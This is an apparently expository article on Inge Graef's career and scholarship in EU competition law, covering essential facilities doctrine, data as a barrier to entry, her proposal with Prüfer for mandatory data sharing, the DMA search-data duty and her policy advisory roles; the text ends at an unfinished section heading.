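# Inge Graef: career, research and policy work in EU competition law

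## Legal training and the Leuven doctorate on access to data, to 2017

Inge Graef is Associate Professor of Competition Law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She works on how European Union competition law applies to digital platforms such as search engines and social networks, and especially to the data they collect. Much of her writing is about how competition law interacts with data protection, consumer law and intellectual property.

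### The legal background

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids firms from abusing a dominant position, meaning market power large enough for a firm to act largely independently of rivals and customers. Having such a position is lawful. To decide whether a firm has one, an authority first defines the relevant market, which is the range of products and the geographic area in which the firm faces close competition. Under the usual substitution test, two products belong to the same market if enough buyers would switch from one to the other after a small price rise. The Commission also defines markets when it reviews large mergers.

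A dominant firm can normally choose whom it deals with. The exception is the essential facilities doctrine, under which it must, in exceptional cases, give rivals access to something they cannot do without. The EU courts worked out the conditions in four cases:

- In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and the UK refused to license their programme listings to a publisher who wanted to print a weekly guide to all channels. The Court of Justice found an abuse. The guide could not exist without the listings, viewers wanted one and had none, and the broadcasters were keeping the market for guides to themselves without an objective reason.
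- In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a large rival's home-delivery network. The Court set a high bar: access must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking, and the owner must have no objective justification. It was no use arguing that a second network would lose money at a small paper's circulation. The publisher had to show that one would not pay even for a paper as large as the rival's.
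- *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a copyright-protected format for reporting drug sales in Germany. Where intellectual property is at stake, the Court held, the firm asking must also intend to offer a new product for which there is potential demand.
- In *Microsoft* (2007), the court below the Court of Justice upheld an order to disclose the information that makers of rival server software needed to work with Windows. It loosened two conditions. A refusal that held back technical development could suffice in place of a blocked new product, and the threat had to be to effective competition, which is less than the loss of every competitor.

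The bar for requiring a firm to share a facility is high because, as Lexxion's *Lithuanian Railways and Slovak Telecom* explains, a duty to share can discourage firms from building one. The courts have since limited the cases in which rivals must meet that bar. Lexxion's *Online platforms and the essential facility doctrine* explains that *Bronner* applies when a firm refuses access outright, but not when it grants access and then hampers it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice adapted the doctrine to digital platforms in *Android Auto*, which Noerr's *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025) discusses. Outside developers need not prove that access is indispensable if the firm built its platform for them to use.

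Four EU laws also recur in Graef's work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 sets duties in advance for gatekeepers, very large platforms that the Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach users. The Digital Services Act, also of 2022, regulates how platforms handle illegal content and wider risks to society, and gives vetted researchers access to platform data. The Data Act of 2023 gives users of connected products rights over the data those products generate. Only the GDPR existed when Graef finished her doctorate, and it did not yet apply, so a company that wanted a dominant platform's data had to try to get it under Article 102.

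### From Maastricht to Leuven

Graef studied European and Dutch law at the universities of Maastricht and Nijmegen. According to Tilburg University's *Personal profile*, she then did a traineeship at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, on competition and public procurement policy. She did a second traineeship at DG Competition, the European Commission department that enforces competition law, where she worked on investigations in the technology sector. She also worked as a paralegal in the competition group of the law firm Allen & Overy in Brussels.

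In October 2012 she joined KU Leuven's Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT, which later became part of the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP). She held a doctoral fellowship from the Research Foundation Flanders. Internet Policy Review's *Inge Graef* names Peggy Valcke as her supervisor and Wouter Devroe as co-supervisor. Researchportal.be's *Inge Graef*, an entry in the Flemish research database, gives the funded project's title as "Data as essential facility: competition and innovation in online media platforms". The thesis title omits only the word "media". In 2014 she was a visitor at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.

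The Commission opened its investigation into Google's search practices in November 2010 and cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in October 2014. Graef's early publications closely followed such developments. In 2014 she published a commentary on the judgment that upheld Microsoft's purchase of Skype, and an article on disruptive innovation and competition law with Sih Yuliana Wahyuningtyas, a frequent co-author in these years.

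### How to judge a market leader that might not last

*Stretching EU competition law tools for search engines and social networks* (Graef, 2015) is the most accessible statement of her early views. Search engines and social networks serve users, who get the service free, and advertisers, who pay to reach them. More users make the platform more valuable to advertisers, an indirect network effect, and the advertisers' money keeps the service free. An authority that looked only at the users' side might mistake the zero price for predation (selling below cost to drive rivals out), when it is how such a platform builds an audience.

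Graef favours defining a separate relevant market for each side of a search platform, rather than one for the whole platform, as long as the authority considers how the two sides affect each other when it assesses dominance. She contrasts search with payment cards. A card payment requires the buyer and the shop to use the same system, so a card company competes only with firms active on both sides. No such transaction links a search user to an advertiser. A travel agency can win users from a search engine without selling advertising, and a social network may compete for advertisers without offering search.

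The Commission was already doing roughly this, but Graef argued that it defined markets too narrowly, by function: general web search in one market, communications apps in another, and social networking in a third. Under that approach, Google and Facebook do not compete for users at all. Yet firms in this sector often compete by launching products that make older ones less important. She gave the example of Microsoft, which the Commission forced to share technology with rivals to preserve innovation around the PC operating system. Google and others then made the operating system less important by moving people's activity to the internet. Graef proposed looser market boundaries. When assessing dominance, she wanted authorities to give less weight to market shares and more to potential competition, looking at how high the barriers to entry are and whether new firms have recently entered.

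Graef used Microsoft's acquisition of Skype as a precedent. The deal would have given Microsoft 80 to 90 per cent of the narrowest possible market, video calls on Windows PCs, but the Commission cleared it. The General Court agreed in 2013 that large shares might prove short-lived in such a young, fast-growing sector. Graef saw no reason to confine this reasoning to communications apps. She noted, however, that the Court of Justice had once treated three years as long enough to call a market share stable, and that Google and Facebook had been more securely in the lead than Skype.

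Graef acknowledged that defining markets more widely makes it harder to find a firm dominant, which limits what a competition authority can do. She also raised the possibility that social networks and mobile apps were already eroding Google's position in search, but in 2017 the Commission still found Google dominant in general search across Europe. Her test does not depend on that guess. Even a 90 per cent share may mean little if newcomers can enter the market easily, though it still indicates dominance if they cannot. The test therefore depends largely on what keeps newcomers out, and by 2015 many people thought it was data.

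### A market for data that nobody sells

Graef took up that question in *Market definition and market power in data* (2015), which won the Young Writer's Award of the journal *World Competition*. She outlined the same argument in *Data Aggregation in the Competition Law Analysis* (2016), which she presented at a Brussels event on 13 May.

Graef first had to show that data can be a barrier to entry, which meant answering several objections from sceptics. She agreed that data is non-rivalrous, meaning that one firm's use of it does not use it up, but argued that the firm holding it can still keep everyone else out. Although data is widely available, a platform needs specific data to run, and a rival search engine gets little help from data about something else. Users can leave data with several services, but network effects make that less likely because people go where the other users already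 are. She largely accepted the objection that returns to scale diminish, so each extra batch of data improves the service by less than the one before. She therefore concluded only that the volume and variety of data *may* form a barrier. How quickly the returns fall is an empirical matter, and it probably differs between services. Two years later, *Big Data and Competition Policy* (Bourreau, De Streel and Graef, 2017), a report for the think tank CERRE, was similarly cautious. According to CERRE's summary, data is a key input to successful applications and algorithms, but not the unique or decisive one.

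A competition authority can define a relevant market for data where firms sell it, and the Commission had done so for years. When TomTom, which made navigation devices, bought Tele Atlas, which sold digital maps, the Commission defined a market for map databases and cleared the deal in its decision of 14 May 2008, *Sache Nr. COMP/M.4854* (2008). It treated databases of financial information in the same way when Thomson bought Reuters. *Big data and merger control in the EU* points out that such cases fit the traditional tools without much trouble. An authority can ask customers what they would switch to.

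A search engine usually uses its query logs to improve its results and target advertising rather than selling them. Without sales there is no supply or demand, and Graef accepts that no relevant market then exists under the current standards. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, said in 2012 that the Commission had never needed to define a market for personal data. In Facebook/WhatsApp, the Commission considered potential markets for the provision of data and for data analytics, but set them aside because neither company was active in them.

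She nevertheless proposed defining a potential market for data, in addition to the markets for the services. First, a firm can use data to spot trends and develop new products as well as to provide its current ones, so firms that offer quite different services may be competing for the same data. Second, some mergers seem to make most sense as a way of getting more data. Her clearest example is Google's purchase of Nest, a maker of smart thermostats. The two companies did not compete in any product market, so there was little to examine in a conventional analysis, although the deal may have strengthened Google's access to data about consumer behaviour. Pamela Jones Harbour, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, had already suggested defining a "putative" market for data useful in behavioural advertising, in her dissent from the agency's decision to let Google buy the advertising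 company DoubleClick.

*Big Mistakes Regarding Big Data* (2014), an article by practitioners, disputes, among other claims, the call to define markets for data that nobody trades. One practical difficulty is deciding where such a market would end, because it is unclear whether online data is interchangeable with offline data, or one kind of online data with another. Graef illustrates the problem with PeopleBrowsr, a company that analysed tweets and went to court in California when Twitter cut off its full access to them. PeopleBrowsr argued that Twitter's data was a "unique and essential input" and that sites like Facebook had no equally rich public record of what users felt and whom they influenced. Twitter replied, in a brief summarised in MLex's *PeopleBrowsr v. Twitter* (2012), that this was a simple contract dispute, since the contract had expired and Twitter's business model had changed.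 The companies settled in 2013, so no court decided how replaceable Twitter's data was.

The next step is to measure power in the potential market. Graef would judge this by how well a firm turns its data into money, using its share of the total turnover of the firms active in that market. If those firms earned €10 billion between them and one of them earned €6 billion, its share would be 60 per cent. In her view, the amount or quality of a firm's data is not an adequate measure, because data goes stale and a firm also needs a good algorithm and a stable base of users who keep supplying fresh data.

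As an alternative she proposed to assess potential competition directly. Four signs would point to dominance:

1. The data is a significant input into end products.
2. The incumbent protects the exclusivity of its dataset, so that competitors cannot freely get the data they need.
3. Few or no actual substitutes are readily available on the market.
4. A potential competitor could not viably collect the data itself and build a dataset of comparable scope.

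The four signs look more useful than the turnover share. Turnover reflects the algorithm, the brand and the sales force as well as the data, and there is no obvious way to separate them. It also misses the firms that matter most in a case like Facebook/WhatsApp. WhatsApp sold no advertising in 2014, so its turnover share would have been negligible, whatever its users' data might later be worth. But the third and fourth signs come very close to *Bronner*, down to the requirement of comparable scope, which recalls the second delivery network for a newspaper as large as the rival's. An authority that had established all four signs would already have shown much of what it needed to prove that the data was indispensable, so the test for having power would partly overlap with the test for having to share.

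The Commission has not adopted the proposal. Its revised notice on market definition, of February 2024, adds guidance on multi-sided platforms and free services, but substitution is still the basic test, and authorities still consider potential competition only after they have defined the market.

### When refusing to share data is an abuse

A case under Article 102 requires both market power and an abuse of it. Graef's doctoral thesis, *Data as essential facility* (2016), is mainly about whether a dominant platform commits an abuse by denying competitors its data. Kluwer Law International published the book version on 27 October 2016 as *EU Competition Law, Data Protection and Online Platforms*.

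Graef had examined the question earlier with Wahyuningtyas and Valcke. Their conference paper, *Assessing access problems in online media platforms*, compares Europe with the United States, where the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* judgment had left very little scope for the essential facilities doctrine. This had been an obstacle for private plaintiffs seeking user data there. Graef and her co-authors found the Commission and the Court of Justice more willing to impose liability. They thought the European requirements were still hard to meet, but that refusing access to data would probably be an abuse in some scenarios.

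Had PeopleBrowsr's complaint arisen in Europe, the company would have had to prove that Twitter was dominant and that nobody could do PeopleBrowsr's kind of analysis without Twitter's data. The second point would be fairly easy to prove if the product were a report on what people say on Twitter, but much harder if it were a report on public opinion. PeopleBrowsr would also have had to show that Twitter's refusal threatened effective competition among analytics firms. If Twitter had claimed intellectual property in its database, a court would have applied the new-product test as well. Twitter could still have tried to justify its refusal.

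These conditions involve a choice about which innovation to protect, which Graef discusses at length in the thesis. She links competition *in* a market, where rivals offer better versions of the same product, to sustaining innovation. Competition *for* the market, where a firm replaces the leader by offering something different, is linked to disruptive innovation. If Google had to share its search data, other search engines could improve, and users would benefit fairly soon. But the same order might weaken the incentive to invent a successor to the search engine, as well as Google's own incentive to invest. An authority cannot fully protect both kinds of competition, and it has to choose between them when, for example, it decides how strictly to apply the new-product condition, since relaxing it helps imitators at the leader's expense. The book ends by proposing a framework for applying the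 doctrine to data, which Graef revised in 2019.

Data also differs from a newspaper delivery network in that much of it is about people. The GDPR provides a less intrusive way to obtain such data through data portability, a user's right to receive personal data they have provided and move it to another provider. Graef wrote about portability between social networks in 2015, before the regulation was final. *The right to data portability in the GDPR and EU competition law* stresses that the right covers only data the user provided. Each user must also exercise it individually, so a newcomer would get far less than the incumbent's full dataset. An order under Article 102 could require the incumbent to share all of it, but the incumbent would still need a lawful ground under data protection law to disclose it.

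In the last part of the book, Graef asks how far data protection can count in competition cases. She gives the subject three chapters, the third of them on data protection as a "non-efficiency concern". It is fairly conventional to treat privacy as an aspect of quality if users care about it when they choose a service, so that a merger that lets a platform offer less of it harms them much as a price rise would. Treating data protection as a non-efficiency concern goes further, because an authority would protect people's data as a value in its own right, even without any expected loss of competition. The case law did not encourage this approach. In 2006 the Court of Justice had said in *Asnef-Equifax* that the sensitivity of personal data is not, as such, a matter for competition law, and the Commission took the same line in Facebook/WhatsApp. Defenders of this division of labour can say that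 data protection authorities exist for the purpose and know the field better. But a case like Facebook/WhatsApp raises both kinds of concern at once, and Graef later worked on getting the regulators to cooperate.

Her Leuven fellowship ended on 1 January 2017. She stayed for seven more months in the university's research group on consumers, competition and the market, and joined Tilburg Law School the same year.

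## Tilburg and the case for mandatory data sharing, 2017 to 2021

Graef started at Tilburg as an assistant professor. According to Tilburg University, she belongs to two of its research institutes: TILT, which works on law, technology and society, and TILEC, which brings together lawyers and economists. In 2018 she held a visiting appointment at Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law. The economist Jens Prüfer, who co-wrote the main proposal of these years with her, was also at TILEC.

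In her doctoral work Graef had tried to extend competition law to cover data, but by 2021 she wanted a new law. The two efforts overlapped. She and Prüfer were already writing about the limits of data portability in 2018, and in 2019 she was still trying to fix the essential facilities doctrine.

### Bridges, data and rankings

The essential facilities doctrine goes back to *Terminal Railroad*, a 1912 US case about a group of railways that controlled the bridges across the Mississippi at St Louis. Access to a bridge is easy to define, and the bridge stays the same from year to year. In a 2019 article in a Montreal law journal, Graef asked how the doctrine could work when the asset is data or a place in a ranking. EU enforcers had not used it recently, although it kept coming up in policy debates as a way to open markets dominated by large technology companies.

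Because data goes stale, a competitor needs a continuing supply of it. Search rankings are an even more unusual case. A shopping site usually appears in Google's results already but wants a better position, and a search engine cannot put every site at the top. The dispute is then mostly about equal treatment. *Bronner*, which concerned a newspaper publisher shut out of a delivery network, does little to settle that question.

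The Commission had just dealt with such a dispute without using the doctrine. In *Google Shopping* (2017), it fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting competitors. Those competitors in effect wanted the same prominence, but the Commission treated the favouritism as an abuse in its own right and did not ask whether prominence was indispensable. In *Google Android* (2018), it objected mainly to tying, because Google required phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search app and browser too. Graef wrote that the Google cases seemed to bypass the doctrine. Bypassing it makes an authority's job easier, but makes it harder for a dominant firm to know when it may keep an asset to itself.

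Graef wanted the doctrine's conditions to follow economic interests more closely. The new-product condition, for example, depends on intellectual property, which has little to do with how competition works in the market. She put more weight on the market's characteristics. If network effects and switching costs protect the leader, a successor may never displace it, so there is a stronger case for helping firms that would only improve on the existing product. If the leader is easier to displace, an authority has more reason not to intervene, to preserve the incentive to invent a replacement.

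The Court of Justice has since narrowed the doctrine's reach instead. In September 2024 it upheld the *Google Shopping* fine, finding that the *Bronner* conditions did not apply because Google had let competing services into its results and then treated them worse than its own. *Android Auto* (2025), the judgment on platforms built for outside developers, began when Google refused to make an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers work with its in-car system. The Court required only that access would make the app more attractive to drivers, although Google could still refuse if, for example, the app would endanger the system's security.

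Many disputes over rankings and app platforms therefore now fall outside *Bronner*. It probably still covers search logs, since Google collects them for its own use rather than for outsiders. The DMA has a separate rule on rankings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) finds that Google Search breaks this rule by favouring Google's own services, including shopping, flights, trains and accommodation.

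### Why some markets tip

In *Governance of data sharing*, published in *Research Policy*, Graef and Prüfer (2021) proposed making data sharing compulsory without requiring a finding of abuse. Graef was mainly responsible for the law and Prüfer for the economics. Their proposal covers only user information, meaning raw data that a service logs at almost no cost about users' choices and characteristics, such as their clicks, locations and preferred languages.

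The economic argument comes from a model by Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller. They call a market data-driven if a firm's marginal cost of innovation falls as it gets more user information. Suppose a small search engine in such a market finds a better way to rank pages. It has few users and little data, so each improvement costs it more than it would cost the leader. If it invests heavily anyway and launches a better product, the leader copies the improvement cheaply and regains its lead in quality. The small engine is left with few users and little revenue to cover its investment.

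Investors expect this, so they do not fund the attempt. The leader knows they will not, so it can innovate less too. This is market tipping, in which one firm dominates and neither it nor its competitors have much reason to innovate. The harm does not depend on prices, so it can occur even when the service is free.

Tipping can also spread from one market to another. For example, search queries about places are useful for running a map service. In the model, a firm with a data-driven business can enter a neighbouring market, dominate it in the long run and repeat the process elsewhere, provided entry is not too expensive.

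Prüfer and Schottmüller found that compulsory sharing could reduce tipping and raise innovation and welfare overall, but only if the feedback from data to innovation is strong enough. Graef and Prüfer cite some evidence of such feedback. In a study of Yahoo, more data improved search quality, and personal information made the search engine learn faster. In research on Amazon, the company's forecasts improved as it accumulated data over time, though with diminishing returns.

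In 2015 Graef had left open how quickly those returns fall. The rate matters a great deal here because the duty to share data would apply only in markets that pass a test for being data-driven. Tobias Klein and colleagues were still developing that test in 2021, so Graef and Prüfer were designing a regulator before anyone could say with confidence which industries it would regulate.

Graef and Prüfer argued that existing law could not address market tipping. The essential facilities doctrine deals with exceptional refusals by individual firms, whereas tipping results from the structure of a market. They knew of no EU abuse case that had forced access to data in the markets that concerned them, although national authorities had intervened over datasets in older industries such as gas supply in France and lotteries in Belgium.

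Data portability has a different weakness. When someone moves their data to a new search engine, its other users get better results too, but the person moving the data has little reason to consider that benefit, so too few people will do it. Those who do move their data leave a copy behind, since the GDPR does not make the old provider delete what it has handed over.

### Who would have to share

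Prüfer and Schottmüller had suggested that every firm in a data-driven market could share its user information. Graef and Prüfer thought this would burden small firms and benefit large ones most, because large firms have other data to combine with what they receive. They proposed instead that only firms with at least 30 per cent of the market should have to share.

They took the number from EU rules that presume certain agreements between suppliers and distributors to be harmless when each firm's share is 30 per cent or less. The 50 per cent share at which EU law presumes dominance would catch only the incumbent, and they also wanted to reach markets where a few firms were still racing for the lead. By their figures:

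- Google had more than 90 per cent of the search market in every European country, so it would have to share.
- Booking had 41 per cent of online travel agencies' global revenue and Expedia had 32 per cent, so both would have to share if a test showed that the market was data-driven.
- Tripadvisor had 4.6 per cent of that revenue and would be exempt.

At most three firms can reach the threshold in a market. Graef and Prüfer wanted authorities to apply it flexibly, ideally using a firm's share of users, because revenue is only a rough guide to how much user information the firm collects.

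The duty would cover raw user information but not algorithms or processed data. A firm spends money on analysis, and might spend less if it had to give the results away. It gets raw user information as a by-product of running its service, so having to share that should weaken its incentives less. Recipients would also have to develop their own methods of analysis, which could lead to more varied products. The price would equal the marginal cost of obtaining the information, which is roughly zero.

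Any organisation, including a charity or public body, could receive the data if it was active in the industry or explained how it would use the data to serve users. Gatekeepers could not, because Graef and Prüfer feared that the largest platforms would use the scheme to expand into new markets. This exclusion fits poorly with their travel example. Booking has been a gatekeeper since 2024, so it would have to give Expedia its data and receive none in return, even though the 30 per cent rule was partly meant to avoid distorting competition between two leading firms.

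### Who would run the scheme

Mandatory data sharing can fail if firms supply incomplete data or if recipients misuse it. Business partners often enforce agreements by threatening to end the relationship, but that threat would not work on a dominant firm that would rather not share. Courts can impose penalties, but they are expensive to use and know little about particular industries. Graef and Prüfer therefore chose regulators, and proposed putting a public body between the firms supplying data and those receiving it.

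Graef and Prüfer argued for an intermediary partly because it would require fewer connections. If *n* firms share data with *m* recipients, direct sharing needs *n* × *m* connections, while an intermediary needs only *n* + *m*. With 3 sharing firms and 100 recipients, direct sharing needs 300 connections and an intermediary needs 103. Graef and Prüfer preferred to go further and pool the data. The 3 firms would send their data to one place, and recipients would send their machine-learning algorithms there to be trained. Only 3 data links would remain, and no recipient would hold the raw data.

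Someone has to investigate whether a market is data-driven, decide who must share what, and then enforce the decision by running the infrastructure. The three governance options divide this work differently between national competition authorities and a new European Data Sharing Agency:

| Option | Investigation | Decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU agency | The agency | National authorities, voting on the agency's board | The agency |
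| 2. Cooperation network | One lead national authority | The network of national authorities | The lead national authority |
| 3. Mixed | One lead national authority | The network of national authorities | The agency |

The first option follows the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises credit rating agencies and leaves decisions to a board of national supervisors. The second follows consumer law, where national authorities choose which of them is best placed to coordinate a case. Under the GDPR, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, which can cause problems if that authority lacks resources. In the second and third options, the lead authority would circulate a draft decision. If it rejected other authorities' objections, a European Data Sharing Board made up of the heads of the national authorities would decide.

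Graef and Prüfer favoured the mixed option, which needs only one technical operation and uses existing investigators. The second option would require all 27 national authorities to have the capacity to run a data pool.

### Free-riding, privacy and capture

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright found that data sharing could have a downside for consumers, because an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data may compete less hard beforehand. This can happen when what a service learns from one user improves it for others, as in Google Maps. When a service mainly learns one person's habits, as a Nest thermostat does, firms compete harder for users if there is no sharing, so sharing brings less benefit.

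Graef and Prüfer answered that, even in the first case, Hagiu and Wright found that expected welfare rises whenever sharing gives the entrant some chance of winning, and otherwise stays the same. They added that the possible harm to consumers does not arise where the service is already free, but a free search engine can still compete less hard by investing less in quality or showing more advertisements. Hagiu and Wright also found that sharing helps consumers only if the recipient is far enough behind the leader. This supports making Google share data with a tiny search engine much more than it supports an exchange between Booking and Expedia.

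Privacy is a harder problem because protecting people can make the data less useful. If a firm removes only names and similar identifiers, a recipient with other data may work out who the users are. If it shares only totals, recipients learn little. Synthetic data can imitate the patterns in a real dataset but loses the record of what a particular user liked before.

Pooling avoids much of this trade-off because algorithms can train on detailed data that recipients never see. Graef and Prüfer acknowledged that a trained model can still reveal information about the people in its training data, and that the authority's security would need close attention. A pool of raw data from the largest firms in an industry would be an obvious target for hackers.

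They also thought a new law could provide the lawful ground the GDPR requires, so firms would not need each user's consent. They expected this to be controversial. To limit the risk, the law would let recipients use the data only for a stated purpose. For example, a firm that received data to improve its search results could not use it for direct marketing.

A regulator that works closely with an industry may come to serve it. Graef and Prüfer proposed separating investigators from the technical staff. The technical staff would be independent experts with fixed terms and limits on taking jobs at firms they had dealt with. National authorities could also block a decision by a captured lead authority or agency. These safeguards mostly concern officials' loyalties. The sharing firms would still know far more about their own data than the regulator, so even an honest regulator might not notice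 if some of it was missing.

EU constitutional law would also limit a data-sharing agency's powers. Under the *Meroni* judgments of 1958, EU institutions may not hand broad discretion to bodies that the treaties did not create. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted the EU securities authority's powers over short selling because legislation defined them precisely. The data-sharing agency's powers would need similarly tight limits, which would be easier to set if the test for a data-driven market gave clear answers and officials did not have to make many judgments about, say, an applicant's business plan.

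### The search-data duty in the Digital Markets Act

The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, before Graef and Prüfer had finished revising their article. What is now Article 6(11) requires gatekeepers that run search engines to give competing search engines ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Graef and Prüfer considered this insufficient because it does not cover other data-driven markets or large firms that are not gatekeepers. In practice, the obligation applies only to Google, which Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) identifies as the only gatekeeper designated for a search engine.

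Google began licensing a dataset in March 2024, the day before it had to comply. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, describes the dataset using the text of the Commission's later decision. Google released the data quarterly, and it was four and a half months old on average when it arrived. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly that text in the previous 13 months. Small search engines already see plenty of common searches but lack the rare ones, which this threshold removed.

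According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the dataset omitted 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries and attracted no meaningful uptake. After two years of talks, the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must comply, and adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

Providers of AI chatbots may receive the data if their chatbots offer search, although Google had excluded them. They may use it to improve search, including how a chatbot finds the web pages it bases an answer on, but not to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or systematically reproduce Google's results. A recipient must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Graef and Prüfer would have admitted a newcomer with a convincing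 plan.

In other respects the Commission's decision comes closer to their proposal. Google does not have to share its algorithms. The price covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. That is more than the near-zero price Graef and Prüfer wanted, but Google had asked for a price based on the data's value. Unlike their proposal, the decision allows a recipient large enough to be a gatekeeper to get the data, though Google may be able to charge it an additional margin.

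The greatest difference is that Google will supply the data directly to each recipient, with no agency or pool in between. The 2021 article's arithmetic gives little reason to object to the lack of an agency, because only one firm is sharing data. With 100 recipients, direct supply needs 100 connections, while supply through an agency would need 101. A pool would need only one, and recipients would not receive the raw data.

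Without a pool, the Commission must rely on altering the data and policing its recipients. Google must remove account details and exact times, and suppress queries that are very long or contain rare terms such as full names and passwords. Each user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Unlike Google's old threshold, which counted the people who had typed a query, this one counts those who might have typed it, so an unusual combination of ordinary words can remain in the data. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before getting access and at least once a year afterwards.

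The European Commission says these contractual rules reduce the remaining risk of identification to an insignificant level. But Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said in a statement quoted in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) that the decision would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies "without adequate anonymization of the data".

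Google challenged the order at the General Court on 29 September. It also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). No ruling on that request had appeared by early December. Unless the court grants the suspension, Google must start sharing in January 2027, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

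## Advising on platform policy and linking regulators, 2018 to 2024

While Graef and Prüfer were developing their data-sharing scheme, the European Commission and the Dutch government were asking academics when the law should require a platform to share its data, and Graef advised both. She also co-chaired a forum for the regulators that apply competition, data protection and consumer law to the same companies. None of these roles gave her a vote on legislation, and the public record mostly shows how officials planned to use the advice, rather than what it changed.

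### The Commission's expert group on platforms

According to Tilburg University, Graef belonged to the expert group of the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy from 2018 to 2023, though some older biographies, including CERRE's, still list the post as current. The Commission's page on the Observatory says the experts advise on trends, help the Commission plan its annual work, and analyse practices that might harm businesses using a platform, such as opaque rankings or limits on offering better terms elsewhere. The group could not investigate a company or propose a law. In its second term it had 15 members, and its chairman was Alexandre de Streel, one of Graef's co-authors on the 2017 CERRE report.

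The group released a *Progress Report* on data for public comment in July 2020. It appeared in the name of the whole group, so there is no telling which parts, if any, Graef wrote. The experts gave three reasons why a platform might keep data from the businesses that use it:

- It may be protecting its own business. Accommodation sites usually withhold guests' contact details from hotels so that the two do not arrange bookings without them.
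- It may fear that a business partner will become a competitor, as Microsoft feared with the browser company Netscape.
- It may offer a competing product itself. The experts suspected Google of reserving some innovative Android functions for its own apps.

A hotel that is refused its guests' details cannot tell why the platform refused. The experts therefore advised against a single rule for all platforms. They also warned that a general duty to share could ruin new platforms, whose main asset may be their data. They wanted more evidence first, including on whether a platform that refuses to share should have to justify the refusal, rather than the other side having to prove it wrong. Their advice was more cautious than Graef and Prüfer's proposal, although that proposal's 30 per cent threshold would have exempted most newcomers.

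The European Commission said the progress reports would provide evidence for its planned law on gatekeepers. It had announced that plan before the reports came out, so the group did not originate it. The Commission published the five papers that made up the group's final report on 26 February 2021, ten weeks after it had proposed the DMA.

### A Dutch study on mandatory data sharing

Graef's part in the Dutch advice is easier to identify, because she is one of six named authors. *Exploring data sharing obligations in the technology sector* (Van Gorp, de Bijl and colleagues, 2020) advised the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, which already had criteria for making firms share data. For example, sharing had to serve a public interest, and the data had to be hard for others to collect. Voluntary agreements between firms also had to have failed, and a duty to share could not substantially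 weaken firms' incentive to invest in data. The study applied these criteria to search engines, social networks, banks, business software and platforms that shut out dependent developers.

On the search case, Van Gorp and colleagues cited research in which a search algorithm improved little after a fairly low number of queries, so Google's competitors had enough data on popular searches or could get it. But Microsoft had told the authorities reviewing its search deal with Yahoo that rare queries made up 20 to 25 per cent of the total, and that an algorithm was still learning fast from those. Together, these points suggest that a duty to share data would help competitors little unless it covered rare queries. Google and the Commission later fought over that coverage.

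Van Gorp and colleagues advised authorities to tackle anti-competitive conduct before ordering a company to share data with competitors. If a company ties its search engine and browser to its operating system, giving competitors its search data may not help them grow. Ending the tie might also make the order unnecessary, if the tie kept the data exclusive.

Where an order was still needed, they wanted sharing to be mutual. The market leader would have to share first, but all its competitors would have to exchange the same kinds of data. Otherwise the second-largest firm could combine the leader's data with its own and become the next dominant firm. Payment would not prevent this, since a firm that pays for data would still have more of it than the firm that sold it. Graef and Prüfer would have let a small search engine receive data without giving any. Mutual sharing better prevents a rival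 from becoming dominant but burdens small firms more, and Graef co-authored both proposals within a few months. The DMA requires search data to be shared in only one direction, for a price, so the legislators did not follow the Dutch study on this point.

Mona Keijzer, the junior minister responsible, sent the study to parliament in March 2021. In her letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Keijzer, 2021), she said the ministry would use it to develop Dutch policy and in EU discussions on the Data Governance Act, the DMA and the coming Data Act. This is the clearest documented link between Graef's commissioned work and legislation, but the study was by six people, and the letter is a statement of intent that does not connect it to any particular provision.

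Graef also co-wrote *Business-to-Business data sharing* (Martens, de Streel and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Commission's research centre. The study carries a disclaimer that its findings do not imply a policy position of the Commission.

### The Digital Clearinghouse

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had complained since 2014 that authorities applied competition, consumer and data protection law in isolation. In 2016 it proposed a Digital Clearinghouse where they could exchange information. According to the EDPS's *Digital Clearinghouse 2.0*, the first meeting took place in Brussels in May 2017. From 2019 the forum's hosts were a research centre at the University of Namur, Graef's institute TILT, and the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Graef co-chaired the forum from 2019 to 2021.

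More than 25 authorities attended the Digital Clearinghouse's fifth meeting, on 5 June 2019. According to its statement (2019), they spent the morning on free services, using a draft paper by the universities of Namur and Tilburg, and the afternoon on two recent actions against Facebook, one under German competition law and one under consumer law. The Digital Clearinghouse reported that the sixth meeting, in November, included case studies on access to car data and on the UK's Open Banking scheme.

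The voluntary forum could help officials understand each other's laws, but it could not decide a case or tell an authority to drop one, so it could do little when two authorities were pursuing the same company. It met for the last time in June 2020. The EDPS has since proposed a successor in which authorities might eventually share information about ongoing investigations, but it expects that this would need new legislation.

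### One company, three laws

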